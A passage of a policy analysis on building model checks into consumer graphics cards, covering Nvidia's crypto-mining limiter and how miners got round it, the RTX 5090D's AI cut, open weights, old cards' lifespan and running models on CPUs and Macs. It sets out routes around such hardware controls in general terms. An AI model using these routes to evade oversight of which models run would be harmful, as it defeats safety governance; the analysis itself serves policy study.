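| Circuits that slow language models | A new chip |
| Guarantee processor on the data path | A new circuit board or a new chip |
| Enclosure that disables the card | A new card |

Designs that need new hardware would reach homes slowly. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, August 2026) described a graphics card market with almost no new products. Data centres have bought so much memory that refreshed cards with more of it would cost even more than current ones, which discourages makers from releasing them. A new security chip would reach homes only after the next generation of cards came out and people bought them.

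### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to a model check on consumer cards so far is a limiter on mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Until 2022, miners earned Ethereum when their computers won rounds of a continuous guessing contest. Graphics cards were good at this, and when Ethereum's price rose sharply, miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

In February 2021 Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, the number of guesses a second, by about half. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter acted only on Ethereum's algorithm and its close relatives. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time, without display outputs.

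An Nvidia spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the card's crypto mining limiter. Nvidia also promised not to slow cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

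The first version of the limiter partly failed after less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter, and RTX 3060 cards could mine at full speed with it in some configurations, though some of the limiter's other checks still worked. Nvidia said that it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in the AnandTech article *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and that the driver had no expiry date.

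Nvidia could not fix the cards it had sold, but it could change new ones. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 would work only with a driver from late April or newer. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought Nvidia had probably blown one or two fuses on the chip so that it rejected older firmware. The newer firmware would reject older drivers, and the newer driver would enforce the limit. This is rollback protection, which both the firmware licence and the signed denylist would also need.

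Later that month Nvidia added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these models had first been sold without the limiter, so the new cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label, and that cards already sold would not change. Nvidia left out the $1,500 RTX 3090, which gave miners a poorer return on its price, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*.

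Miners took longer to get round the revised limiter. In May 2022, about a year after the labelled cards went on sale, the mining company NiceHash announced software that it said completely removed the limit on some of them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) judged that people could get round most or all of the limiter by the time Nvidia dropped it.

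Ethereum made the question irrelevant on 15 September 2022, when it stopped using mining. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a surviving offshoot of Ethereum and measured 75 million guesses a second with an old driver and 103 million with the new one. The old driver therefore slowed the card by about 27% in that test, much less than the half that Nvidia originally announced.

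### One algorithm and millions of models

The limiter shows that a maker can build a check for a specific workload into consumer cards and prevent new cards from working with old drivers. It is weaker evidence that a card could recognise a particular model, because Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect.

Smith describes it as a very distinct workload, limited by memory bandwidth and consisting almost entirely of reads from random addresses. Games and most other computing are very different, and AnandTech never saw the limiter slow anything else. Two language models of the same size may differ only in their weights, so a limiter like Nvidia's might detect that a card was running a language model but not which one.

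Nvidia also had only one algorithm to look for during the limiter's whole life. Ethereum paid only for results from exactly the prescribed calculation, so a miner who altered the calculation earned nothing. By contrast, a model still works after fine-tuning or quantisation, and a denylist has to keep up with thousands of new uploads a day.

Smith estimated that an unthrottled RTX 3060 earned miners about $5 a day in profit. Halving its output would cut that by at least half, because the card would still use electricity, and many miners would buy something else. Someone who wants an answer from a banned model isn't running the card for profit and could easily put up with half speed, so slowing the card would deter them less.

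The RTX 5090D, a Chinese version of the RTX 5090, comes closer to a control on AI. Nvidia made it to stay under an American export limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that it had the same specifications as the ordinary card except for its AI speed, which was cut by 29%, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* passed on a claim by a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell that the card locked itself about three seconds after it detected AI inference or cryptocurrency mining, but that generative AI was apparently unaffected. Nvidia had not explained how the cut worked.

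A later version has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. Воробьев found it about 5% slower than the ordinary RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions, and considered the restrictions significant only for running modern AI models. At 4 bits per weight, 24 GB holds at most 48 billion parameters and 32 GB holds at most 64 billion. Less memory therefore limits which models a card can run, and the owner can't undo this with software. But the limit depends only on a model's size, not on whether it is harmful.

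### The case for exempting consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that gaming cards are powerful enough to matter, because the best are not dramatically slower at AI than data-centre GPUs and are arguably better value. Governments could exempt the cards, register them or ban their sale to consumers. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt them if makers take reasonable steps to limit their usefulness in large clusters and nobody can stockpile them.

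They argue first that training a very powerful model across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, and that a state or big company that tried to build a cluster from gaming cards would probably attract attention from inspectors or intelligence agencies. Authorities could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. They add that legal and practical reasons had kept major companies from using consumer GPUs, despite the lower cost.

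That last observation is now out of date. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that the cheapest RTX 5090s in the US cost more than $5,000, against a launch price of $1,999. Businesses buy gaming cards in bulk when AI hardware is scarce enough. Inspectors might still notice a very large cluster, but they could no longer treat every bulk purchase as suspicious.

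The second reason is that small-scale computing will be available whatever governments do. Most of Aarne and Petrie's methods for preventing misuse suit consumer cards poorly, and recalling the cards that people already own would probably be impractical. They consider the possibility that even a few cards in the wrong hands could threaten international security, which might justify putting some form of flexHEG in the most powerful consumer cards. But if a malicious user could use an older card, restrictions on new ones would cost everyone else money and reduce their computing power for little benefit. This argument weakens as older cards become less useful.

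The third reason is that a malicious user with a good card would have no very dangerous model to run on it. Under the controlled deployment that Petrie and colleagues describe, someone with a few gaming cards could fine-tune or run a model, but could not obtain the weights of a powerful one.

### Whether malicious users would lack powerful weights

This third premise assumes that developers keep their best weights secret, but in late 2026 several leading developers publish theirs. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* describes open-weight models as not far behind the closed ones capable of large-scale cyberattacks, and gives GLM 5.2 as an example. The gap of a few months in Hugging Face's survey supports this. FlexHEG devices could not encrypt weights that have already been published, so the premise is false unless the leading open developers stop publishing.

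When a model's weights are public, the hardware needed to run it still provides some protection. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each. That is more than ten times the memory of an RTX 5090, so holding them takes 11 cards, which would cost $55,000 at $5,000 each. If each card drew 576 watts, the maximum Воробьев gives for the Chinese version, together they would need 6.3 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can supply. If the strongest open models of late 2026 are at least as large, one gaming card cannot hold them.

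Eleven cards would run the model quickly, however. DeepSeek-V3 reads only 37 billion parameters for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB a second, so if the cards worked one after another the ceiling would be

1,792 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 97 tokens per second.

A criminal group could get a usable machine for $55,000, and anyone with less money could rent one. One commenter on the forum post had used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, through a company that runs such models in confidential mode, which prevents the company from reading the conversations. A check on gaming cards would not affect either option.

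A single consumer graphics card can run smaller models. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a widely downloaded version without refusals, needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, leaving about 2.5 GB of working memory on a 16 GB card. Whether a model of that size is dangerous depends on the type of harm. Aarne and Petrie would expect such a model to matter less as stronger models became available to defenders.

Aarne and Petrie's conclusion can hold without the premise about weights. If people already have both capable models and capable cards, restricting new cards achieves less, and the two would rely on police and intelligence agencies, assisted by AI, to stop malicious users. But the exemption would then mean accepting a risk that their original argument implied was small.

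### Cards built like games consoles

As a cheaper alternative, Aarne and Petrie suggest in a footnote that governments could encourage makers to sell most consumer AI chips in a restricted form, like today's games consoles, on which it is difficult to run arbitrary software. Governments might impose a small tax on general-purpose chips, or on features such as the fast networking that clusters need. If most people only needed a limited range of functions, most new chips would be hard to misuse and less worth stockpiling.

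Game consoles accept only approved software, which shows that this kind of restriction can work on a mass-market device. Smith compares the way Nvidia's revised cards enforced a minimum driver version to console security, which Nvidia knew from supplying the chip for the Nintendo Switch. The forum commenter who had used Kimi K3 said that, despite great interest, nobody had published a way to run unapproved software on a recent iPhone with a recent operating system. The commenter expected Nvidia's protections to be less robust because far fewer people had tested them.

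But a console-like card would restrict which programs run without restricting which model weights they load. If Nvidia approved a chatbot program that could open any model file, its users could run any model. Apple's Neural Engine already allows this, since Apple's software signs whatever model the user compiles. To restrict models, the approved programs would have to check them or come with a fixed set.

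A small tax on general-purpose cards might not change much. A 5% tax on a $2,000 card is $100, and buyers have recently been paying $3,000 above the launch price. People who want a general-purpose card for AI would pay the tax, while gamers might accept the restricted version to save money. That could still help prevent stockpiling, because fewer general-purpose cards would be in circulation, but it would not stop a determined person from buying one.

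### What games, research and open drivers would lose

The checks would affect games the least. The mining limiter did not affect them, and the RTX 5090D kept its full graphics speed. A check that looked only at large blocks of weights would rarely interfere with a game, and Nvidia could sign its own DLSS networks. The main nuisance would be compulsory driver updates, since a new driver sometimes breaks an older game.

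Research would lose more from an allowlist. When Nvidia announced its mining limiter, it pointed out that its cards are programmable and that users keep finding new applications for them, including weather simulation and gene sequencing. The limiter targeted one mining algorithm, so it did not affect these uses. An allowlist would block any that used an unapproved network, and a student with one gaming card is less able to apply for approval than a company with a legal department.

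Open-source drivers would be a particular problem for a check that relied on the driver. Linux developers are writing Nova, a new driver for Nvidia cards that loads Nvidia's signed firmware onto small controllers on the chip. If the model check were entirely in the firmware, Nova would keep working, and the check would apply to its users too. The mining limiter, however, relied partly on the driver, and on signature checks that rejected modified versions of it. If a card accepted only drivers that Nvidia had signed, anyone who changed an open driver would need a new signature before they could test it.

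Putting the check in firmware would avoid this, but the check would be harder to write there and would add more code that outsiders can't inspect. The kernel developers compiled their account of Nvidia's boot process from public drivers and documents and warn that it may change.

### Why a maker might agree

Besides getting cards to gamers, Nvidia had two commercial reasons for the mining limiter, according to Smith. Miners would have to buy the dedicated mining cards, which sold for higher prices, and fewer used gaming cards would reach the market when mining collapsed. Used cards had flooded the market after the 2018 collapse. Nvidia lost few sales because of the limiter, since gamers were waiting to buy every card it could make.

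Some of those conditions exist again. Gaming cards are going into AI servers, and Nvidia sells more expensive products for that purpose, so it could have a motive to slow AI work on GeForce cards or make them awkward to use in groups. But that motive gives it no reason to treat models differently, because it loses just as many professional sales when a business runs an approved model on a rack of gaming cards as when the business runs a banned one.

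The forum author could not explain why Nvidia would want to limit which models its customers run, and thought this was a harder problem than the technology. A buyer who disliked the check could choose another maker's card. A maker that added the check would also have to pay for appeals, updates and wrongly refused models.

A law could probably bring model checks to consumer graphics cards by making them a condition of sale in a large market. Nvidia cut the AI speed of the RTX 5090D by 29% because it could not otherwise sell the card in China, and it aimed as close to the legal limit as it could, with a score of 4,750 against a maximum of 4,800. Without a law, a check would last only as long as it suited the maker. Nvidia removed its limiter on cryptocurrency mining after less than 20 months, about a month after Ethereum mining ended.

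## Models already downloaded and graphics cards already sold

A law that made model checks a condition of sale would apply only to cards sold after it took effect. By then, people would already own graphics cards without the check and have model weights saved on their disks. The weights don't wear out, and owners replace their cards slowly. Meanwhile, developers keep publishing models that do more with the same amount of memory.

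### Weights published before the rule

If governed cards go on sale in 2030 and someone tries to run a model published in 2026, the authority behind the check would have three options.

The authority could have new cards refuse models that people have already downloaded. An allowlist would do this by default, because nobody would have signed manifests for those models. But a new card would then run none of the 3.2 million models now on Hugging Face until the authority approved them. A company with a product built around Llama 3.1 8B could not run it on new computers until that model was approved.

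Alternatively, the authority could download old public models, test them and sign them without the developers' help. It could also skip the tests and sign everything that was public on a certain date, so that the rule applied only to later models. A list with one 32-byte hash for each model on Hugging Face would take up about 102 MB, or a few times that if most entries contained several files. The authority would have to collect the hashes by the cut-off date. It could not exempt older files without a list, because a chip cannot check when a file was first published, and people would pass off new models as old ones. A blanket approval would still miss private fine-tuned models. It would also include the models that had prompted the rule, unless the authority left them out.

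The last option is to ban known copies. The authority could put fingerprints of the original model, its popular quantised versions and its best-known fine-tunes on a denylist. The list would never be complete, because new variants cost almost nothing to make. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine the safeguards of a commercial OpenAI model. A similarity test would catch many of the variants but, like any such test, would risk false matches.

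Hardware controls don't affect cards that lack them. To run an old model, a person needs the file, a program and the card, and none of them expires or needs an internet connection. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run quantised models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't monitor them. If Hugging Face deleted a model, people could still copy it from one another. Gomes doubts that any one country could contain weights that have already spread.

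A chipmaker could try to add the check to old cards through an update, but owners could keep the driver and firmware they have. When Nvidia tightened its mining limiter, it changed only newly made cards. Gamers need new drivers for new games, so many would eventually install the update, but someone who wanted to avoid it could keep an old card in a second computer used only for running models.

### Replacing the chips in data centres

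Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, the work on the most capable models. Adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years from when the manufacturer begins serious work. After the new generation goes on sale, the old one would stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis of Nvidia chips by the research group Epoch AI. If serious work began in January 2027, the changeover would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

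Old chips drop out of frontier work quickly because companies install so many new ones. Petrie and Aarne note that this would take longer if installations grew more slowly. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres companies planned to build by 2030, because developers might keep using those buildings and chips for years afterwards.

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covered only development. Ansari reports that the same study added another four years for the chips to become widespread enough.

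| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks because Onni Aarne worked on both. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* would cut about a year from the CNAS estimate for the most secure version, though its author is quite uncertain.

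Governments may be able to verify what data centres are doing without waiting for new chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that verifying compliance with AI rules in data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres. The conclusion does not cover enforcement, which a home computer would need.

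### A census of existing chips

Aarne and Petrie propose tracking old chips while they remain in use. Authorities would first take a census of AI chips, using chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They would then register each chip and its owner, and recall some chips to add flexHEG parts. The threshold for registration could be low because a register costs little to run and would make it much easier to tighten oversight if a type of chip turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

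Inspectors would visit registered sites at random. For a chip without flexHEG, they would check that the registered owner still had it and that it was not part of a large unregistered cluster. They would also look for unregistered clusters in data centres and unregistered production in chip factories. Owners would send broken flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could keep a working device by reporting it as scrap.

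The plan suits data centres because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and keep them in a limited number of large buildings. Export controls already require the companies to keep records. Retrofitting would also be manageable. If a technician needed half an hour per chip (an illustrative figure), retrofitting a data centre with 100,000 chips would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for a team of 28.

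Aarne and Petrie expect very high but not perfect coverage. Governments could press companies to falsify their records, and nobody could prove that a secret government data centre did not exist. They think the uncovered computing power could fall to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer cards.

By that comparison, the census would do little about home use. Aarne and Petrie say a flexHEG system could do without a register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, they could block every violation, and nobody was worried about ungoverned chips being used to break the rules. A register of home cards would be impractical, because the cards are spread over millions of homes and change hands privately. The last condition would also fail, because the authority would be worried about old cards running banned models.

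### How long old cards stay in homes

A graphics card can remain useful for running a model at home long after it is no longer worth using for frontier training. Companies that train frontier models compete with others that have the newest chips, and an old chip takes up power and space that a new one would use better. Home users don't face that competition. They need a card with enough memory to hold the model's weights and enough speed to generate text as fast as they read it.

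A simple model gives an idea of the timescale. If owners retire a fraction *r* of the old cards each year, the share left after *t* years is

share remaining = (1 − r)^t.

If they retire a fifth each year, 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of the cards remain after five years and 0.8^10 ≈ 11% after ten.

Steam, Valve's online games shop, surveys its users' computers every month, and the results suggest that a fifth is too high. In October 2025 the most common graphics card was Nvidia's RTX 3060, released in February 2021, with 4.47% of the total (Insider Gaming, *Steam's Most Popular GPU Is Over Four Years Old*, 2025). A year later its share was 3.78% (Schroth, *November Steam Survey*, 2026), a fall of about 15%. The number of computers with the card would have fallen by less if the total number of gaming computers grew, so the table includes a version that assumes 5% growth.

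| Cards retired each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the simple assumption | 33% | 11% |
| 15%, from the RTX 3060's share | 43% | 19% |
| 11%, the same with 5% growth in computers | 55% | 30% |

If the old stock shrank by 15% a year, it would take almost 14 years to fall to a tenth of its size. Designing the governed cards would add one to four years, for a total of roughly 15 to 18 years, compared with 3.7 to 7.9 years for frontier development.

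One card over one year is weak evidence, and the Steam survey is noisy. Cards with 16 GB of memory had a 25.9% share in July 2026, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026), and 17.07% in November, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Gamers did not discard a third of these cards in four months, so the mix of computers surveyed must have changed. Other cards have also stayed in use for years. The GTX 1650, from 2019, had a 2.63% share in January 2026, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 joins the RTX 3060* (2026), and 2.61% in July, according to TweakTown (2026). In January, Valve also found the GTX 960, from 2015, in 0.19% of surveyed computers, about half the share of the new RTX 5090.

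High prices are slowing the replacement of older graphics cards. James (2026), in *Why is the NVIDIA RTX 3060 still the most popular GPU*, attributes the card's lasting popularity to the cost and scarcity of its immediate successors. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* (2026) reports rumours from spring 2026 that manufacturers would start selling new RTX 3060s again because of the memory shortage. A law on model checks would therefore have to cover newly made cards with old designs.

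The law could also slow the decline. People would have a reason to buy ungoverned cards before the deadline, and afterwards an old card would be worth more to anyone who wanted to run a banned model. Owners sell many of the cards that disappear from the survey, or put them in another computer, instead of scrapping them.

Gomes accepts that old chips will run for years without controls but does not think this defeats hardware governance. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the phase-out of leaded petrol both set stricter standards for new production while allowing several years for the transition. On this view, governments only need to control new computing power entering the market, and the ungoverned share will shrink.

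Measured in computing power, the share would shrink quickly. If the world's installed computing power doubled every year and all new chips were governed, the 43% of old chips left after five years would provide

0.43 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 1.3%

of the total. That would be a great success for a rule on frontier training, which needs a large amount of computing power. But 43% of the old cards would still be working, and each could run a model by itself. The comparison with petrol also breaks down, because a tank of leaded petrol is gone after one use, whereas a graphics card can answer questions for a decade.

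### What a card bought in 2022 can run now

Nvidia's RTX 4090 came out in October 2022 with 24 GB of memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the largest model that would fit on it at about 4 bits per weight. The estimate includes room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and for the software that runs the model. In gibibytes (GiB), a unit about 7% larger than the gigabyte, the sum for a model with 27 billion parameters is

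13.6 for weights + 6.6 for the conversation + 2.0 for software = 22.2 GiB.

The RTX 4090 has enough memory to run Qwen3.8-27B, including the popular version that doesn't refuse requests. Epoch converts the card's 24 GB to 22.4 GiB, which the model only just fits. Graphics memory comes in binary sizes, so the card has 24 GiB and the limit is closer to 30 billion parameters. The card reads its memory at about 1,000 GB a second, so it could produce up to about 69 tokens a second.

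The best model that fits on the same card has improved a great deal since 2022. The table lists models from Epoch's study that fit within the limit. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36% |
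| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | April 2025 | 15 billion | 68.9% |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023. Epoch's data put it at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2 27B, which scored higher a year later. Epoch gives distillation as one of the reasons.

Cheaper cards can now run better models too. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model from May 2025, a small Qwen model trained on the output of the much larger R1, scored 61%, slightly more than the 60% Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. At Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights take 4.4 GB, leaving plenty of room on a 12 GB RTX 3060 from 2021.

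These scores probably overstate the abilities of small models. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be larger. Models that reason at length before answering also need more working memory. Epoch estimates that their average output is up to 20,000 tokens, which would take about 15 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB. Epoch calculates that this would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090, though smaller models also need less working memory per token.

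Few homes have a 24 GB card. According to HardverFokusz.hu, these cards made up 2.32% of the November 2026 survey, compared with 20.81% for 12 GB cards and 35.01% for 8 GB cards. Most owners of old cards are therefore limited to models of perhaps 8 to 15 billion parameters. Someone determined to run a larger model could buy a used 24 GB card.

### How far home models lag the frontier

Epoch measured how far the best open models that fit on a single consumer card lag behind the best models overall. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and took the average time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro and 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The longer lag in human ratings fits the suspicion that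 small models do better on standard tests than in real use. But the consumer-card models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for the best models overall.

Epoch used "a consumer card" to mean the best one on sale at the time. It allowed models of up to 28 billion parameters when that was the 24 GB RTX 4090, and up to 40 billion once the 32 GB RTX 5090 was out. Part of the progress therefore came from new cards, and someone who keeps a 24 GB card will gradually fall further behind than these figures suggest.

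The 2026 measurements cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

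| Comparison with the best models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Models for one consumer card, 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open models of any size, general ability, 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models of any size, cyber capabilities, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open models of any size, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The four-month figure does not apply to home computers, because the leading open models have become far too large for them. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 GB, and it would take 59 RTX 4090s to hold them in memory. A home user has to wait until someone publishes a much smaller model with similar abilities.

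In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as the open-weight GLM 5.2 would fit on a single RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, by late 2027, and called this estimate conservative. GLM 5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, can already do serious damage with enough hardware. Epoch reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

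If Osman is right, such a model could run on cards people already own before any consumer card with a model check goes on sale. Even if chipmakers started work in January 2027 and needed only one year, the first cards with the check would go on sale in early 2028. Only 0.37% of the computers in Valve's January 2026 survey had an RTX 5090, but that was before nearly two more years of sales. Smaller models with the same abilities would probably run on 24 GB cards later.

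How much old cards matter depends on what the authority wants to prevent. If it wants to control the most advanced models, old cards become less important each year, because those models keep improving and, as Aarne and Petrie argue, defenders with more computing power can use stronger models. If it wants to keep a fixed ability, such as writing attacks on browsers, out of private hands, old cards become more important as long as developers keep publishing smaller models that have it.

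Decisions about publishing model weights would affect old cards more than a rule about new chips would. If every developer stopped releasing weights, RTX 4090 owners could still run and fine-tune models people had already downloaded, but they would no longer get a much better model every few months. Under a chip rule with no limit on publication, old cards could run better and better models until their owners replaced them.

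## Running models on ordinary processors, Apple computers and phones

Even if every graphics card had a working check, people could still run models on other processors. The processors in desktop computers, Macs and phones can all do the matrix multiplications that a language model needs. Most are slower than a good graphics card, but some can use much more memory, which suits the design of current large models.

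### Mixture of experts and slow memory

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. According to *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026), recent models typically have between 8 and more than 256 experts in each layer. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability, and the model runs the few with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by probability. Some models also have a shared expert that runs for every token (*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, 2025).

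The computer has to hold all the experts in memory but reads only the chosen ones. At 100 GB a second, roughly what a desktop computer's memory delivers, the speed ceilings for two models might be

dense, reading 15 GB per token: 100 ÷ 15 ≈ 7 tokens per second

mixture of experts, reading 2 GB per token: 100 ÷ 2 = 50 tokens per second.

A larger model can run faster than a smaller one if it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it takes up 17.5 GB, more than the dense model, but reads only about 1.5 GB per token. Developers can therefore add experts, which usually makes a model more capable, without slowing it down much. The largest of these models don't fit on gaming cards, which have fast memory but at most 32 GB of it. They can fit in ordinary computers, which have slower memory but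 can have hundreds of gigabytes.

The memory-speed ceiling predicts the speed of dense models better than that of mixture-of-experts models. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared Apple's M4 Max with Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark desktop machine. The M4 Max reads memory twice as fast, at 546 GB a second against 273. With 4-bit models, it was 1.8 times as fast on the dense Gemma 4 12B, but only 1.5 times as fast on the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b and 1.25 times as fast on another, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Mixture-of-experts models read less memory per token, so they spend a larger share of their time on other work and gain less from faster memory.

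### Desktop and server processors

A typical desktop CPU has two memory channels. With DDR5 memory at 6,000 million transfers a second and 8 bytes per transfer, they deliver 96 GB a second. Many current desktops can hold up to 256 GB. A server CPU with twelve channels of slightly faster memory reaches about 614 GB a second and can hold terabytes, enough to store all 336 GB of DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. Generating each token requires reading 18.5 GB, so the server could run the model at no more than 614 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 33 tokens a second, about a third of the limit for eleven RTX 5090s.

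Tests on phones suggest how close a CPU can get to its ceiling. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the CPU of a Xiaomi 15 reads memory at 57 to 60 GB a second and runs Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits at 13 tokens a second. The weights take up about 3.5 GB, so the ceiling is about 17 tokens a second, and the phone reached nearly 80% of it. A desktop CPU that reached the same share of its ceiling would run the 15 GB dense model at about 5 tokens a second, roughly reading speed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a ceiling of 64 tokens a second on the same desktop, and would run at about 21 even if it reached only a third of that.

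A computer can also divide a model between its CPU and a small graphics card. *Efficient CPU-GPU Collaborative Inference for MoE-based LLMs on Memory-Limited Systems* (2025) describes a system in which the card handles attention while the CPU runs experts from main memory. Apex, the system in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026), chooses where to run each expert at run time, based on the number of tokens waiting for that expert and the measured time to compute on either processor or to move the weights. It produced output 31% faster on average than the best earlier system.

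Splitting a model this way would complicate a check on the card, because some of the weights might never reach it. An allowlist could block any incomplete model, but the owner could then run the whole model on the CPU. A denylist based on similarity could compare only the weights loaded onto the card.

### Apple's computers

In a Mac with Apple's own chips, the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine share one pool of memory, so the GPU can run models far too large for a gaming card (*Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, 2026). Apple (2026) announced the M5 Max with up to 128 GB of memory at 614 GB a second, and the M5 Ultra with up to 512 GB at 1,200 GB a second. The smaller M5 Pro reads memory at 307 GB a second, and MacRumors reports that a Mac mini with this chip starts at $1,699.

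The Mac Studios with the most memory are expensive and sometimes unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* tested a 256 GB machine costing $12,299 in September 2026, when the 512 GB version was not yet on sale. Apple had dropped the 512 GB option from the previous model during the 2026 memory shortage, according to iClarified (2026). Still, one 512 GB machine could hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits and run it at up to 65 tokens a second, while the eleven RTX 5090s needed to hold it would cost about $55,000.

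People can also connect several Macs. Geerling linked four with 1.5 TB of memory in total (*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*). That would barely hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, which takes up 1.4 TB, and would leave little room for a conversation.

*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine programs for running models on Macs. The table combines some of its results with speeds from RigBase, a site that compiles other sources' published measurements for home computers.

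| Mac | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, 64 GB | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 8 | 40 to 67 | Zhang and colleagues |
| M5 Pro, 64 GB | Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 8 | 9 to 10 | Zhang and colleagues |
| M5 Max, 48 GB | Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4 | 177 | RigBase |
| M5 Ultra, 256 GB | Hy4 Flash | 4 | 52 to 56 | RigBase |
| M5 Ultra, 256 GB | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 6 | 97 | RigBase |
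| M5 Ultra, 256 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 28 to 114 | RigBase |

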